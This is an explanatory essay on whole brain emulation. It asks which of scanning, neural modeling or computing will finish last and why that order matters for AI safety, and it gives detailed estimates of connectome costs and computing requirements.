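# Scanning, neural modeling or computing: which brain-emulation technology finishes last, and why the order matters for safety

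## The three technologies and the argument about their order

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a particular brain into a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model of its cells and connections from the scan, and run the model. If the model were accurate enough, it would think and act much as the person would have. Nobody has done this with a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what an emulation would require. They drew on a two-day workshop that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

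Brain emulation needs three technologies: scanning, neural modeling and computing. They are unlikely to be ready at the same time, and some writers on AI risk think it matters a good deal which one comes last. If scanning or computing comes last, they expect the first machine minds derived from the brain to be copies of people, who want roughly what people want. If neural modeling comes last, engineers may learn enough about the brain to build a powerful AI before they can copy a person, and that AI would have no human motivations.

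### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom take the word "emulation" from computer science, where one machine runs another machine's software by reproducing its internal workings. They contrast it with simulation, which has to match only some properties of the original. They also give a stricter version. Treat the brain as a system whose state x changes from moment to moment by a rule f, under inputs I, and whose outputs O depend on the state through a function g:

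x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabeling of the states. A chatbot trained on somebody's letters might simulate that person for a few hours, but it would not emulate them, because its internal processes are different from theirs.

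No model could meet the strict definition for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial errors grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation's behavior may then differ from what the original brain would have done, but it is still something that brain might have done.

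They also rank degrees of success. A complete scan and a full inventory of parts are milestones but not emulations. A functional brain emulation shows brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A species-generic emulation has the full range of typical human behavior and can learn as humans do. An individual emulation resembles its original more than it resembles any other brain, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The safety argument requires at least a species-generic emulation, since anything less might lack ordinary human motives. Copying particular trustworthy people would require an individual emulation.

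### What each technology contributes

Scanning supplies the structure of one particular brain: its cells, their connections, and whatever chemistry the model turns out to need. Technicians would fix and stain the tissue, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and match each severed fiber to its continuation on the other side of the cut. Neuroscientists already do all of this routinely, but an emulation would require doing it over far larger volumes with far less tolerance for damage. The neurons and the synapses between them must then be traced through the images to produce a map called a connectome. Sandberg and Bostrom count this tracing as part of interpreting the scan, but it fits better under scanning for questions about order, because it still produces a description of structure.

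Neural modeling supplies the rules for simulating the scanned structure. A connectome shows that one neuron contacts another, but it does not by itself show how strongly or quickly the second neuron responds, or how the synapse changes with use. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) illustrates how much there is to find out. Neurons come in many types, and they compute inside their branches as well as at the cell body. They use around 10 common neurotransmitters and some 200 less common signaling chemicals. They also influence each other without synapses, through local electric fields and chemicals that diffuse between cells.

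Sandberg and Bostrom proposed learning all these rules through a cycle in which researchers combine large-scale scans with laboratory experiments on neurons, build models from the two, and use the models to choose the next experiments. Eth doubts that this would be enough, because tissue in a dish can behave quite differently from tissue in a living brain. He thinks emulation will probably require large numbers of probes small enough to record activity inside synapses in living brains.

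Computing supplies the memory, processing speed and data transfer needed to run the finished model. It also has to simulate a body and possibly the body's surroundings.

The 2025 *State of Brain Emulation* report divides the work differently, into recording brain activity, mapping brain wiring, and modeling. Mapping the wiring corresponds to scanning, without any additional chemical information. Modeling includes both the rules and the machines that run them, so computing is no longer a separate category. Recording activity has no direct counterpart in the 2008 division because recordings are not part of the finished emulation. Modelers need recordings of living neurons to infer the rules and check them, so a shortage of recordings would appear in the 2008 division as a delay in neural modeling.

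### How much detail a model needs

All three technologies depend on how finely the model has to represent the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted an eleven-level scale of detail from one the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. From level 4 onward, each level mostly keeps what the previous level includes and adds finer detail.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
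| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the links that all members of a species share |
| 3 | Analog network population | Groups of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | How neurons fire, and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments of each cell |
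| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behavior of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

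In an informal poll, workshop participants favored levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9, even if later ones could run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 is the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual, and that fully accounting for the effects of ion channels and chemical signals probably requires level 6 or finer.

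For levels 4 to 6, the participants agreed on a scanning resolution of about 5×5×50 nanometers, because the thinnest nerve fibers and the necks of the small spines that carry many synapses can be 50 nanometers across or less. Resolving them takes images at a scale of about 5 nanometers. A human brain of 1.2 liters contains roughly 10²¹ boxes measuring 5×5×50 nanometers.

Discussion has relied on these figures ever since, more than an informal poll justifies. The roadmap's acknowledgements list thirteen workshop participants, and they were estimating something nobody had tried. The poll also depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, the details below matter only through their summed effects. Computers have such a level, so one can emulate an old machine by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents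 in its circuits, but turbulent fluids have none. If the brain turned out to be like turbulence in this respect, whole brain emulation would be infeasible, and the order of the technologies would not matter.

The choice of level also changes how much each technology has to achieve. Coarse models require much more understanding, because someone has to work out what a whole neuron or a whole region computes. Fine models rest on physics and chemistry that scientists know better, but they require far more computing and a great deal more data. So a team that cannot find adequate rules at level 4 might move to level 6, where it would need more hardware and a harder scan. Computing can then replace neural modeling as the last technology to finish, with no change in neuroscience. Anyone forecasting the order therefore has to specify which level they assume.

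### Emulation, neuromorphic AI and synthetic AI

The safety argument compares three kinds of machine intelligence. Emulation copies a particular brain. Neuromorphic AI uses principles taken from the brain without copying any particular one. (Engineers also use "neuromorphic" in a different sense, for computer chips with brain-like circuits.) Synthetic AI, which Eth calls *de novo*, is built with little or no detailed knowledge of the brain. Today's language models are synthetic AI, because their artificial neurons are only loosely based on biology and their abilities come from training.

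The boundary between emulation and neuromorphic AI is blurred. Eth puts a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between the two. Katja Grace (2014) summarized the relevant chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, which also covers low-fidelity emulations. Such an emulation might be humanlike without being any specific human, or it might do some human tasks while being alien in other respects. TheLAST possibility is a problem for anyone who treats emulation as the safe option, because a bad emulation could be hard to tell apart from a neuromorphic AI.

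Neuromorphic AI and emulation differ most clearly in the knowledge each requires. Eth says that neuromorphic AI takes more conceptual understanding, and emulation more understanding of details. Sandberg and Bostrom make nearly the same distinction. They argue that emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and that researchers could know all of that and still have no insight into how the parts produce intelligence. But they add that in practice researchers would need some functional understanding to recognize which data matter and to test whether the model works.

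### The spillover argument

That leftover need for understanding is where the safety argument begins. Spillover is the use of knowledge gained on the way to emulation to build neuromorphic AI instead. Suppose that neural modeling finishes last. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scanners can already map a human brain well enough, and computers can already run the result. Only the rules for cells and synapses are incomplete.
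2. Researchers learn those rules piecemeal, and some pieces are useful before the set is complete.
3. Builders of neuromorphic AI can work with an incomplete set, because they can fill the holes with algorithms of their own. Builders of an emulation cannot, because their model has to behave as one particular brain does.
4. So neuromorphic AI becomes possible before human emulation does, which leaves a gap between the two.
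5. Somebody uses the gap to build it.
6. A mind assembled from general principles of the brain lacks whatever gives human beings their motivations.
7. So AI without human motivations comes first.

Now suppose that scanning or computing finishes last:

1. Researchers already have rules for cells and synapses that are good enough for an emulation.
2. They are waiting for a map of somebody's brain, or for a large enough machine to run it on.
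3. Neither a better scanner nor a bigger computer reveals a new principle of intelligence, so the final advance helps emulation and does little for neuromorphic AI.
4. So the first brain-derived mind is a copy of a person, and has that person's motivations.

Both conclusions concern minds derived from the brain. Synthetic AI could arrive before any of them, whatever the order.

In the first case, Eth directly supports premise 3. He points out that a neuromorphic AI doesn't have to match any brain one-to-one, so its designers can leave parts of the brain unexplained and use other methods for the same tasks. For premise 6, he reports Bostrom's ranking of neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the three kinds and explains it by two opposing effects. The more a system resembles a brain, the messier it is and the harder it is to give it the values its designers choose. A second effect takes over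 only when the resemblance is very close, because the system then inherits compassion and other human values from its original. Expected safety therefore follows a J-shaped curve, falling at first as resemblance to the brain increases and then rising steeply. This curve comes from reasoning, since nobody has built the systems needed to measure it.

The argument is weaker in the second case. Premise 3 there concerns only the final advance, but neuromorphic AI does not have to wait for that advance. If neural models are finished while scanners are still catching up, anyone can use those models in the meantime. Eth raises a similar concern, that it may be bad if neural probes lag far behind neuroscience, because that favors neuromorphic AI over emulation. This counts against the claim that it is safe for scanning to finish last, but it is not a clean counterexample, because his probes would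 record living activity as well as map structure, so they belong partly to scanning and partly to neural modeling. Computing has a similar problem. Eth presumes that emulation needs more hardware than neuromorphic AI does, in which case a shortage of computing holds back emulation first.

A deeper difficulty affects both cases. If knowledge of cells and synapses gives little insight into intelligence, as Sandberg and Bostrom allow, then finishing neural modeling last contributes little to AI, and the first case is less dangerous. If such knowledge gives a lot of insight, then completing it early is dangerous too, and the second case is less reassuring. To defend both parts of the argument, one has to say that the danger lies in a combination. With neural modeling last, researchers would have detailed wiring maps, ample computing and half-working models at the same time, and could tinker until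 they produced something intelligent, even if it resembled no one. With scanning last, they would have good rules for individual cells but no plan of how a human brain arranges them. This position is coherent, but it is a more specific claim about where useful ideas for AI come from than the short version of the argument suggests.

### Where the argument came from

No single publication seems to have introduced the whole argument. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap includes the spillover, but as a benefit. Their reasons to pursue emulation include neuromorphic engineering based on partial results, with uses in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces.

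Six years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated the same spillover as a hazard. Technology that brings emulation closer will often bring neuromorphic AI closer too. According to Eth, this led Bostrom to suggest that even people who think emulation is safer than synthetic AI might do better to promote synthetic AI, to avoid the neuromorphic kind. *Superintelligence 27*, a later installment of the same reading group, likewise lists low concern about neuromorphic AI among the conditions under which Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense. In both summaries, the hazard comes from emulation research as a whole, not from any one of its three technologies.

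The narrower claim, that better neuron models help neuromorphic AI while better scanners do not, developed mostly in online discussion during the 2010s. Eth's paper was an early attempt in a journal to examine the research one technology at a time and determine which kind of AI each favors. The argument's implications for research funding depend on how the difficulties above are resolved.

### The older claim: order and suddenness

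The economist Robin Hanson linked the order to the speed of the change before anyone linked it to the motives of the resulting minds. He had attended the 2007 workshop, and his post *Bad Emulation Advance* (2009) responded to news from IBM. The company had simulated 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses on a supercomputer, more than a cat's brain contains, though the machine took 500 seconds to produce 5 seconds of activity. The US defense research agency DARPA was spending at least $40 million on a processor meant to mimic the mammalian brain. Hanson thought this was bad news because he wanted computing to be ready last.

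His reason was that computing improves steadily and many competing producers sell it. If computing finished last, the first emulations would be expensive, and they would take over jobs gradually as their costs fell. People could see the change coming, and probably no single group would have the computers to itself.

He placed scanning second. It also advances fairly gradually, but the industry is small, so an unexpected investment could produce a surprise result. Once one person's brain has been scanned, there could be billions or even trillions of copies of that person, and copies of the first few people scanned may fill most of the economy by the time anyone scans the hundredth. The team with the first successful scan might therefore gain great power, unless it had made deals with its rivals beforehand.

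Of the three technologies, he feared cell modeling, his term for neural modeling. Progress in cell modeling depends on insight, which is hard to predict, and a sudden advance could set off an unexpected transition. This might create large inequalities in economic and military power, both among the competing teams and for ordinary people whose work the emulations took over. He complained that DARPA, by paying for hardware, was funding "exactly the wrong research".

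A reader of the post asked why scanning was needed at all, since a good enough model of how the brain works could be used to simulate a baby. The objection has some force, because this approach would let a team with excellent neural models skip the wait for a scanner. But the team would need to know how a brain wires itself up as well as how its cells behave. The simulated baby would also be a generic human brain rather than a copy of a particular person, so the case for trusting it would rest on its upbringing.

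Neural modeling is the worst technology to finish last according to both Hanson's claim and the spillover argument, but a person could accept either one and reject the other. In all three of Hanson's cases an emulation arrives, and he compares how abruptly it arrives and who owns it. The spillover argument is about a different kind of mind arriving first. It also gives no reason to prefer computing last to scanning last, a choice on which Hanson had a firm opinion.

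Bostrom made a point related to Hanson's, that the order affects how much warning people would get before emulations arrive (*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*). If scanning or computing is last, working emulations of small animals should come first, then larger ones, and anybody paying attention would notice. If neural modeling is last, the scans and computers may be ready while the models still fail. A human-scale model could then go from useless to working when someone fixes the last serious error, with no series of animal emulations beforehand as warning.

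In the reading group, Grace observed that technology usually improves in small steps, but emulation might jump because it copies an existing design rather than working one out. She compared it to picking the lock on someone else's advanced machinery, where partial progress gives no access until the lock opens. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain and learning from it. Before emulations were cheap enough to replace human workers broadly, growing understanding could make them cheaper, reproduce particular human abilities, or provide useful principles for other AI. He thought this made emulation somewhat unlikely and expected faster AI progress instead. He still allowed for a huge jump if imaging and computing became good enough to run an emulation while neuroscience remained poor.

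Christiano's continuum restates premise 2 of the spillover argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that a model is useless until its last error is fixed. Both can be true only if incomplete rules are worthless for copying a brain but still valuable for designing a new kind of mind. In that case, the sudden arrival of emulations that Hanson feared would come after neuromorphic AI.

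## How to estimate when scanning and computing will be ready

Which of these outcomes is likely depends on when each technology is ready. Scanning and computing are easier to forecast than neural modeling because both already work on a small scale at a known speed and price. We can calculate how long a human brain would take at a rate already achieved, and then how many times faster the work needs to be. More money can provide part of that speedup, since a hundred microscopes cover a hundred times as much tissue as one, but it helps much less with a step that does not yet work at all.

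A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 mm³ and a human brain about 1.2 million mm³, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024). The largest pieces of mouse and human brain mapped so far at single-synapse resolution are about 1 mm³ each. Mapping a whole mouse brain would therefore mean covering about 500 times as much tissue, and a whole human brain about 1.2 million times as much.

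### Preserving and cutting the tissue

Technicians begin by pumping chemicals through the brain's blood vessels to preserve its structure, and then remove the brain. For electron microscopy, they also soak it in heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible. Collins and colleagues report that newer stains penetrate an entire mouse brain. A human brain is about 13 times as wide, and the time a chemical takes to diffuse rises with the square of the distance, so soaking one whole might take 180 times as long. Technicians would probably cut it into slabs first. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that samples 1 mm thick give dependable results, but that clean cuts get harder as brains get bigger. A human brain would make more than 90 such slabs, and technicians would have to match up the severed fibers between them.

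Electron microscopes that shine a beam through the tissue need far thinner sections, around 40 nanometers. One automated cutter collects over 4,000 sections a day, each about 1 mm² in area, for a total of 0.16 mm³ of tissue. At that rate, it would take 8.6 years to cut a mouse brain and about 20,500 years to cut a human brain. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 machines with wider blades, cutting sections of 3 by 3 mm, could finish a mouse brain in two days and a human brain in 11.4 years.

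The main worry in cutting is therefore lost or torn sections, not speed. A human brain would yield more than 3 billion of those larger sections, and each one lost or torn leaves a gap in every fiber that crossed it. E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit that develops an alternative method, points out that nobody has traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue that measures even 1 mm in all three dimensions. The human sample of 1 mm³ is a slab only 0.17 mm thick. E11 Bio has an interest in stressing this problem, but the problem is real, and buying more cutters would not solve it.

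Expansion microscopy avoids most of the cutting by swelling the tissue. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that absorbs water and pushes everything in it apart, ideally by the same factor in every direction. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometers. In tissue swollen 20-fold, that limit corresponds to 12.5 nanometers in the original, fine enough to follow thin nerve fibers. Standard recipes expand tissue 4 to 16 times, and some recent ones reach 40. One 24-fold recipe takes four or five days and works on sections 50 to 70 micrometers thick.

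A human brain swollen 24-fold would be more than 3.5 meters long, so it still has to be cut at some point. Collins and colleagues say there is no proper way to do this yet. The usual embedding materials that hold tissue steady under a blade may prevent it from swelling later, and swollen gel is too elastic to cut cleanly. They suggest cutting with lasers instead. Anyone who bases an estimate on the speed of expansion microscopy is assuming that this problem will be solved.

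### Imaging

Collins and colleagues compared microscopes by price and by the volume of brain each covers. The table uses their figures, with one correction, and adds the cost of the microscopes needed to image one human brain in ten years.

| Method | Evidence | Price of one microscope | Mouse brain, one microscope | Human brain, one microscope | Microscopes for one human brain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
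| Electron microscope with 61 beams | Imaged the 1 mm³ human sample in 326 days | $4 million | 438 years | 1.05 million years | $420 billion |
| Transmission electron microscope with a steered beam | Projected from a working set of four | $500,000 | 203 years | 486,000 years | $24 billion |
| Light-sheet microscope with 4.5-fold expansion | Hypothetical combination | $300,000 | 4.7 years | 11,400 years | $0.34 billion |

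The correction concerns the second row. The instrument's builders estimated that four of these microscopes, running 65% of the time, could image 1 mm³ in 37 days. Collins and colleagues use a monthly rate about 50% higher, which seems to leave out the downtime. With downtime included, $100 million of these microscopes would take about one year to image a mouse brain instead of 0.69, and about 2,400 years to image a human brain instead of 1,667. Upkeep would add a lot to the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues say that maintaining an advanced electron microscope for three to five years costs about as much as buying it.

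The third row is far better, but also the least certain. Wang and colleagues swelled part of a mouse brain, the olfactory bulb, to twice its width and imaged it in ten days. They worked through the gel layer by layer, dissolving each layer with ultraviolet light after imaging it. The images showed axons but were too coarse to show some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues calculated how long the same microscope would take if the tissue had swollen 4.5-fold, which would give enough resolution. They had no data set at that expansion to check this against.

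There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that expansion already competes with one kind of electron microscopy on cheap equipment, even if it never achieves the table's roughly ninetyfold advantage over the 61-beam machine. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues traced neurons densely in tissue swollen 16-fold, using a standard confocal microscope. Imaging about 0.001 mm³ took 6.5 hours, so 1 mm³ would take roughly nine months. By volume of brain, this is slightly faster than the $4 million electron microscope that imaged the human sample. The electron microscope records more image points per second but covers less tissue because it divides the tissue more finely.

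Expansion also lets researchers identify molecules in the tissue. Electron micrographs are gray and show little about which receptors or channels a synapse has, information that a model may need. Researchers can stain expanded tissue with fluorescent antibodies, and they have distinguished about 20 proteins this way. This takes time because a microscope must scan the same tissue again for each new round of stains. Tavakoli and colleagues trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which may avoid some of this repeated scanning.

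X-rays are a third possibility. The SYNAPSE collaboration, a group of about ten synchrotron facilities, has reached a scanning speed of 1 mm³ a minute. At that speed, a human brain would take a little over two years. But the resolution is 300 nanometers, which is fine enough to locate cells and long fibers but too coarse for synapses, and the collaboration has no plans to go finer. Optimistic accounts of scanning include speeds like this one, so readers should check the resolution before comparing them.

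Compression could make the images much easier to store. Scanning a human brain at 10 nanometers and two bytes per point would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Li and colleagues have compressed electron micrographs 128-fold without making later tracing much worse. That would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, or about $200 million of hard disks at the 2023 price that Collins and colleagues quote. Nobody knows yet whether the compressed images would keep everything an emulation needs.

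### Tracing and proofreading

Software then has to follow every fiber through the images. It first lines up neighboring images, and mistakes in this step cause many of the later ones. Neural networks then mark which points belong to which cell. They sometimes break one neuron into pieces (a split) or join two neurons together (a merge). An axon 1 mm long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometers apart, so a program that loses the axon once every 10,000 images will do so about five times.

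People correct these errors by hand, and this proofreading has cost more than everything else combined. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). E11 Bio (2024) gives the same total for proofreading, though its yearly figure of $2 billion over 7 to 15 years would come to $14–30 billion. Such sums are believable given that a project that traced about 1,500 mouse neurons needed over a million manual corrections, or around 700 per neuron, according to E11 Bio.

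The human sample lets us estimate the labor for a whole human brain. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. There are about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, so:

86 billion × 3.5 hours ≈ 300 billion hours

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so this is 150 million working years. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreading, it would cost $3 trillion.

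This figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the reviewers were correcting fragments of neurons, since long axons run out of a slab 0.17 mm thick. Proofreading just the local part of the axon takes about 40 hours for one large mouse neuron, and at that rate the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need 640 billion hours. The figure could be too high because 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few branches. Proofreaders also don't try to correct everything. *Autoproof* (2025) calls a fully correct segmentation intractable at this scale and says that projects aim for a chosen level of completeness instead. The online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a whole brain as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, but this is a convention,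 and no experiment has shown how many wrong connections an emulation can tolerate.

#### What PATHFINDER changed

In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing system that automates much of this checking. It proposes many ways to join the fragments of a neuron. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had verified, then uses a larger region to assess whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. The preprint reports that this speeds up proofreading by up to 84 times.

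Dividing 300 billion hours by 84 leaves 3.6 billion hours, or 1.8 million working years. At $10 an hour, that is $36 billion, which is enormous but no longer absurd. Schons's figure for PATHFINDER's speed, 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue per hour, gives a second estimate. If he means an hour of human work, which fits the earlier cost estimates, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and a human brain 18 billion. The second estimate for a human brain is five times the first because it includes much more correction per neuron than the reviewers of the human sample carried out.

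Ten thousand proofreaders could supply 200 million hours in ten years, so the software would have to improve by another 18 to 90 times for a human brain. For a mouse brain, 370 proofreaders would be enough, costing $74 million at $10 an hour. Both estimates assume that the 84-fold gain carries over to other data. Google's team measured it on unusually clean images of mouse cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues add that other groups still have to validate it.

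The size of the jump also shows why extrapolating from past costs is risky. Schons puts the cost of reconstructing one neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 for recent work on small animals. The cost has halved roughly every five years, if one ignores the differences between species. Proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, and a $1 billion human connectome would require one cent per neuron. At the old rate, that reduction would take more than 80 years. A single release brought an 84-fold gain, which would have taken over 30 years at that rate.

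#### Barcodes

E11 Bio instead makes neurons easier to tell apart before anyone traces them. Its PRISM method uses viruses to deliver genes for marker proteins. Each neuron makes its own random combination of these proteins, which serves as a barcode. Technicians expand the tissue and stain it for one set of markers after another to read the barcodes. If a fiber disappears at a damaged section and a fiber with the same barcode appears on the other side, the software can join them. Barcodes could therefore reduce the damage from lost sections as well as the labor of proofreading.

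*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* describes a test on about 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus. A whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is 120 million times larger. Addgene's catalog of the method's genetic materials, *E11 Bio PRISM Collection*, says the method creates more than 100,000 protein combinations to use as barcodes, so about 700 neurons in a mouse brain would share each one. This causes few problems if those neurons are far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 separate markers, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. They think this compares well with the errors in current electron microscopy.

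For human scanning, delivery is a harder problem than the number of barcodes. A virus injected into the bloodstream currently reaches between 5% and 20% of the brain's cells. The cells also have to make the proteins themselves, so the person would need the treatment while alive, before the brain is preserved. PATHFINDER can work on a brain that is already preserved because it needs only good images. Barcodes may therefore help more with mouse connectomes, which supply data for neural modeling, than with scanning a person.

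#### What automation leaves

If software eventually did all the proofreading, the 300 billion hours of human labor would fall to nearly zero, though computing would replace some of it. Automated tracing of the 1 mm³ human sample occupied thousands of Google's AI chips, and a human brain is 1.2 million times larger. Someone would still have to fix and stain the brain, cut it or swell it without losing fibers, and run the microscopes for between 11,400 and 486,000 machine-years. Chemistry limits how fast several of these steps can go, and Schons doubts that AI can shorten a long chain of them as much as it has shortened tracing.

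He expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars once proofreading is mostly automatic. He multiplies by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first human one at current prices for equipment and storage. But he optimistically budgets only tens of billions for a complete human emulation in the late 2040s, so he must be assuming that prices will fall much further. He allows for his estimates to be off by a factor of ten in cost and by 20 to 50 years in timing. Collins and colleagues think expansion microscopy might make a human connectome feasible in 25 to 50 years, but that electron microscopy is unlikely to do so for a very long time. They call the estimate for expansion microscopy highly uncertain, and it depends on a cutting method that does not exist yet.

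### What it takes to run a brain

The computing requirement depends on how many numbers the machine must store and how often it must update them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated both for two kinds of model. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, and each synapse produces a pulse of a fixed shape. In the other, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. The two models correspond roughly to level 4 and a coarse version of level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of detail.

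| Brain | Neurons | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | One graphics chip (GPU) | One GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | One GPU | One GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | 5–10 petaFLOP/s, 1–2 terabytes of memory | A fairly small GPU cluster |
| Human | 86 billion | About 10 exaFLOP/s, 1–3 petabytes of memory | A cluster close to xAI's Colossus |

FLOP/s measures arithmetic operations per second. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸. The numbers for the mouse and human brains come from the online summary, and Schons associates them with the simplest kind of neuron. He converts them to about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues left the larval zebrafish out of the estimate because they found no reliable count of its synapses.

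A rough calculation reproduces the human figure. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so take the lower one, 10¹⁴. Simulations of this kind usually update every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, or 10⁴ times a second. Suppose each update takes ten operations, which is about right for a pulse of fixed shape. Then:

10¹⁴ synapses × 10⁴ updates per second × 10 operations = 10¹⁹ operations per second

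This is 10 exaFLOP/s. If the machine stores three 32-bit numbers for each synapse, it needs 12 bytes per synapse, or 1.2 petabytes of memory for 10¹⁴ synapses. The neurons add less than a thousandth to the computing total, because there are 86 billion of them and a point neuron takes at most about 40 operations per millisecond.

With five compartments per neuron and around 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, all the neurons together need about 0.4 exaFLOP/s. That is still a small fraction of what the synapses need. The second model needs more computation mainly because its synapses are more complicated and there are so many of them.

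Colossus, the machine in the comparison, is a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that xAI assembled in 2024. Its theoretical peak is over 100 exaFLOP/s at the 16-bit precision these estimates assume, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, for a total of 8 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that simulating a human brain with five-compartment neurons would require a machine of about this class in both memory and speed.

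Clusters have grown since. xAI's next one, Colossus 2, is on the scale of a gigawatt, several times the roughly 140 megawatts that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws with cooling and networking. Its chips also do more work per watt. On paper, one existing data center could now run the five-compartment brain with a fraction of its capacity.

But neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so neither could learn anything new. The safety argument needs a species-generic emulation that can learn. The models also leave out glial cells and the chemical signals that spread between neurons. Adding any of these requires more memory and more operations for every synapse, and nobody has measured how much more.

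### Why memory and wiring may run out first

A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a simulated brain would run, because fetching a synapse's numbers from memory takes longer than doing the arithmetic on them. For each synaptic update, the chip has to fetch those numbers, do a few operations on them and write them back.

In the human case above, reading 1.2 petabytes of synapse data 10,000 times a second means moving 12 exabytes every second. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so all 100,000 chips in Colossus can together read about a third of an exabyte a second. Colossus would have ten times the arithmetic speed needed for a point-neuron brain, but would still run it about 36 times slower than real time because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

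Spikes also have to travel between chips. In 2024, Lu and colleagues published a simulation of 86 billion point neurons on about 14,000 GPUs that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons attributes the slowdown to the connections between the chips. The model had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and its wiring was guessed from brain imaging far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation is evidence that computers can run a model of roughly the right size, but it doesn't show whether the model behaved like a person.

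These limits have been easing slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold, and bandwidth between chips has grown 1.4-fold. At these rates, a tenfold improvement takes about 4 years if arithmetic is the limit, 10 years if memory bandwidth is, and 14 years if bandwidth between chips is. Sponsors can shorten these times by buying more chips, although a larger cluster has to move data across more connections.

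Better software might remove much of the problem. Neurons in the human cortex fire perhaps once or a few times a second, yet the simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate would reduce the computing needed by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire often, and models with detailed ion channels still need continuous updates for the neurons themselves. So far, few of the GPU programs neuroscientists use support event-driven updates.

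The estimate also depends on how fast the emulation must run. An emulation running 100 times slower than life would take over three months to live through a day, but it would still be an emulation, and researchers could study it. Estimating when emulations will compete with human workers requires a much stricter speed threshold. Hanson's gradual transition, in which emulations are expensive at first, concerns this competition.

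### How finer detail could put computing last again

All these estimates assume a level of detail that may be too coarse. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and the result of the calculation above is near the bottom of that range. Zanichelli and colleagues think the uncertainty is still radical, because nobody knows which details an emulation can leave out.

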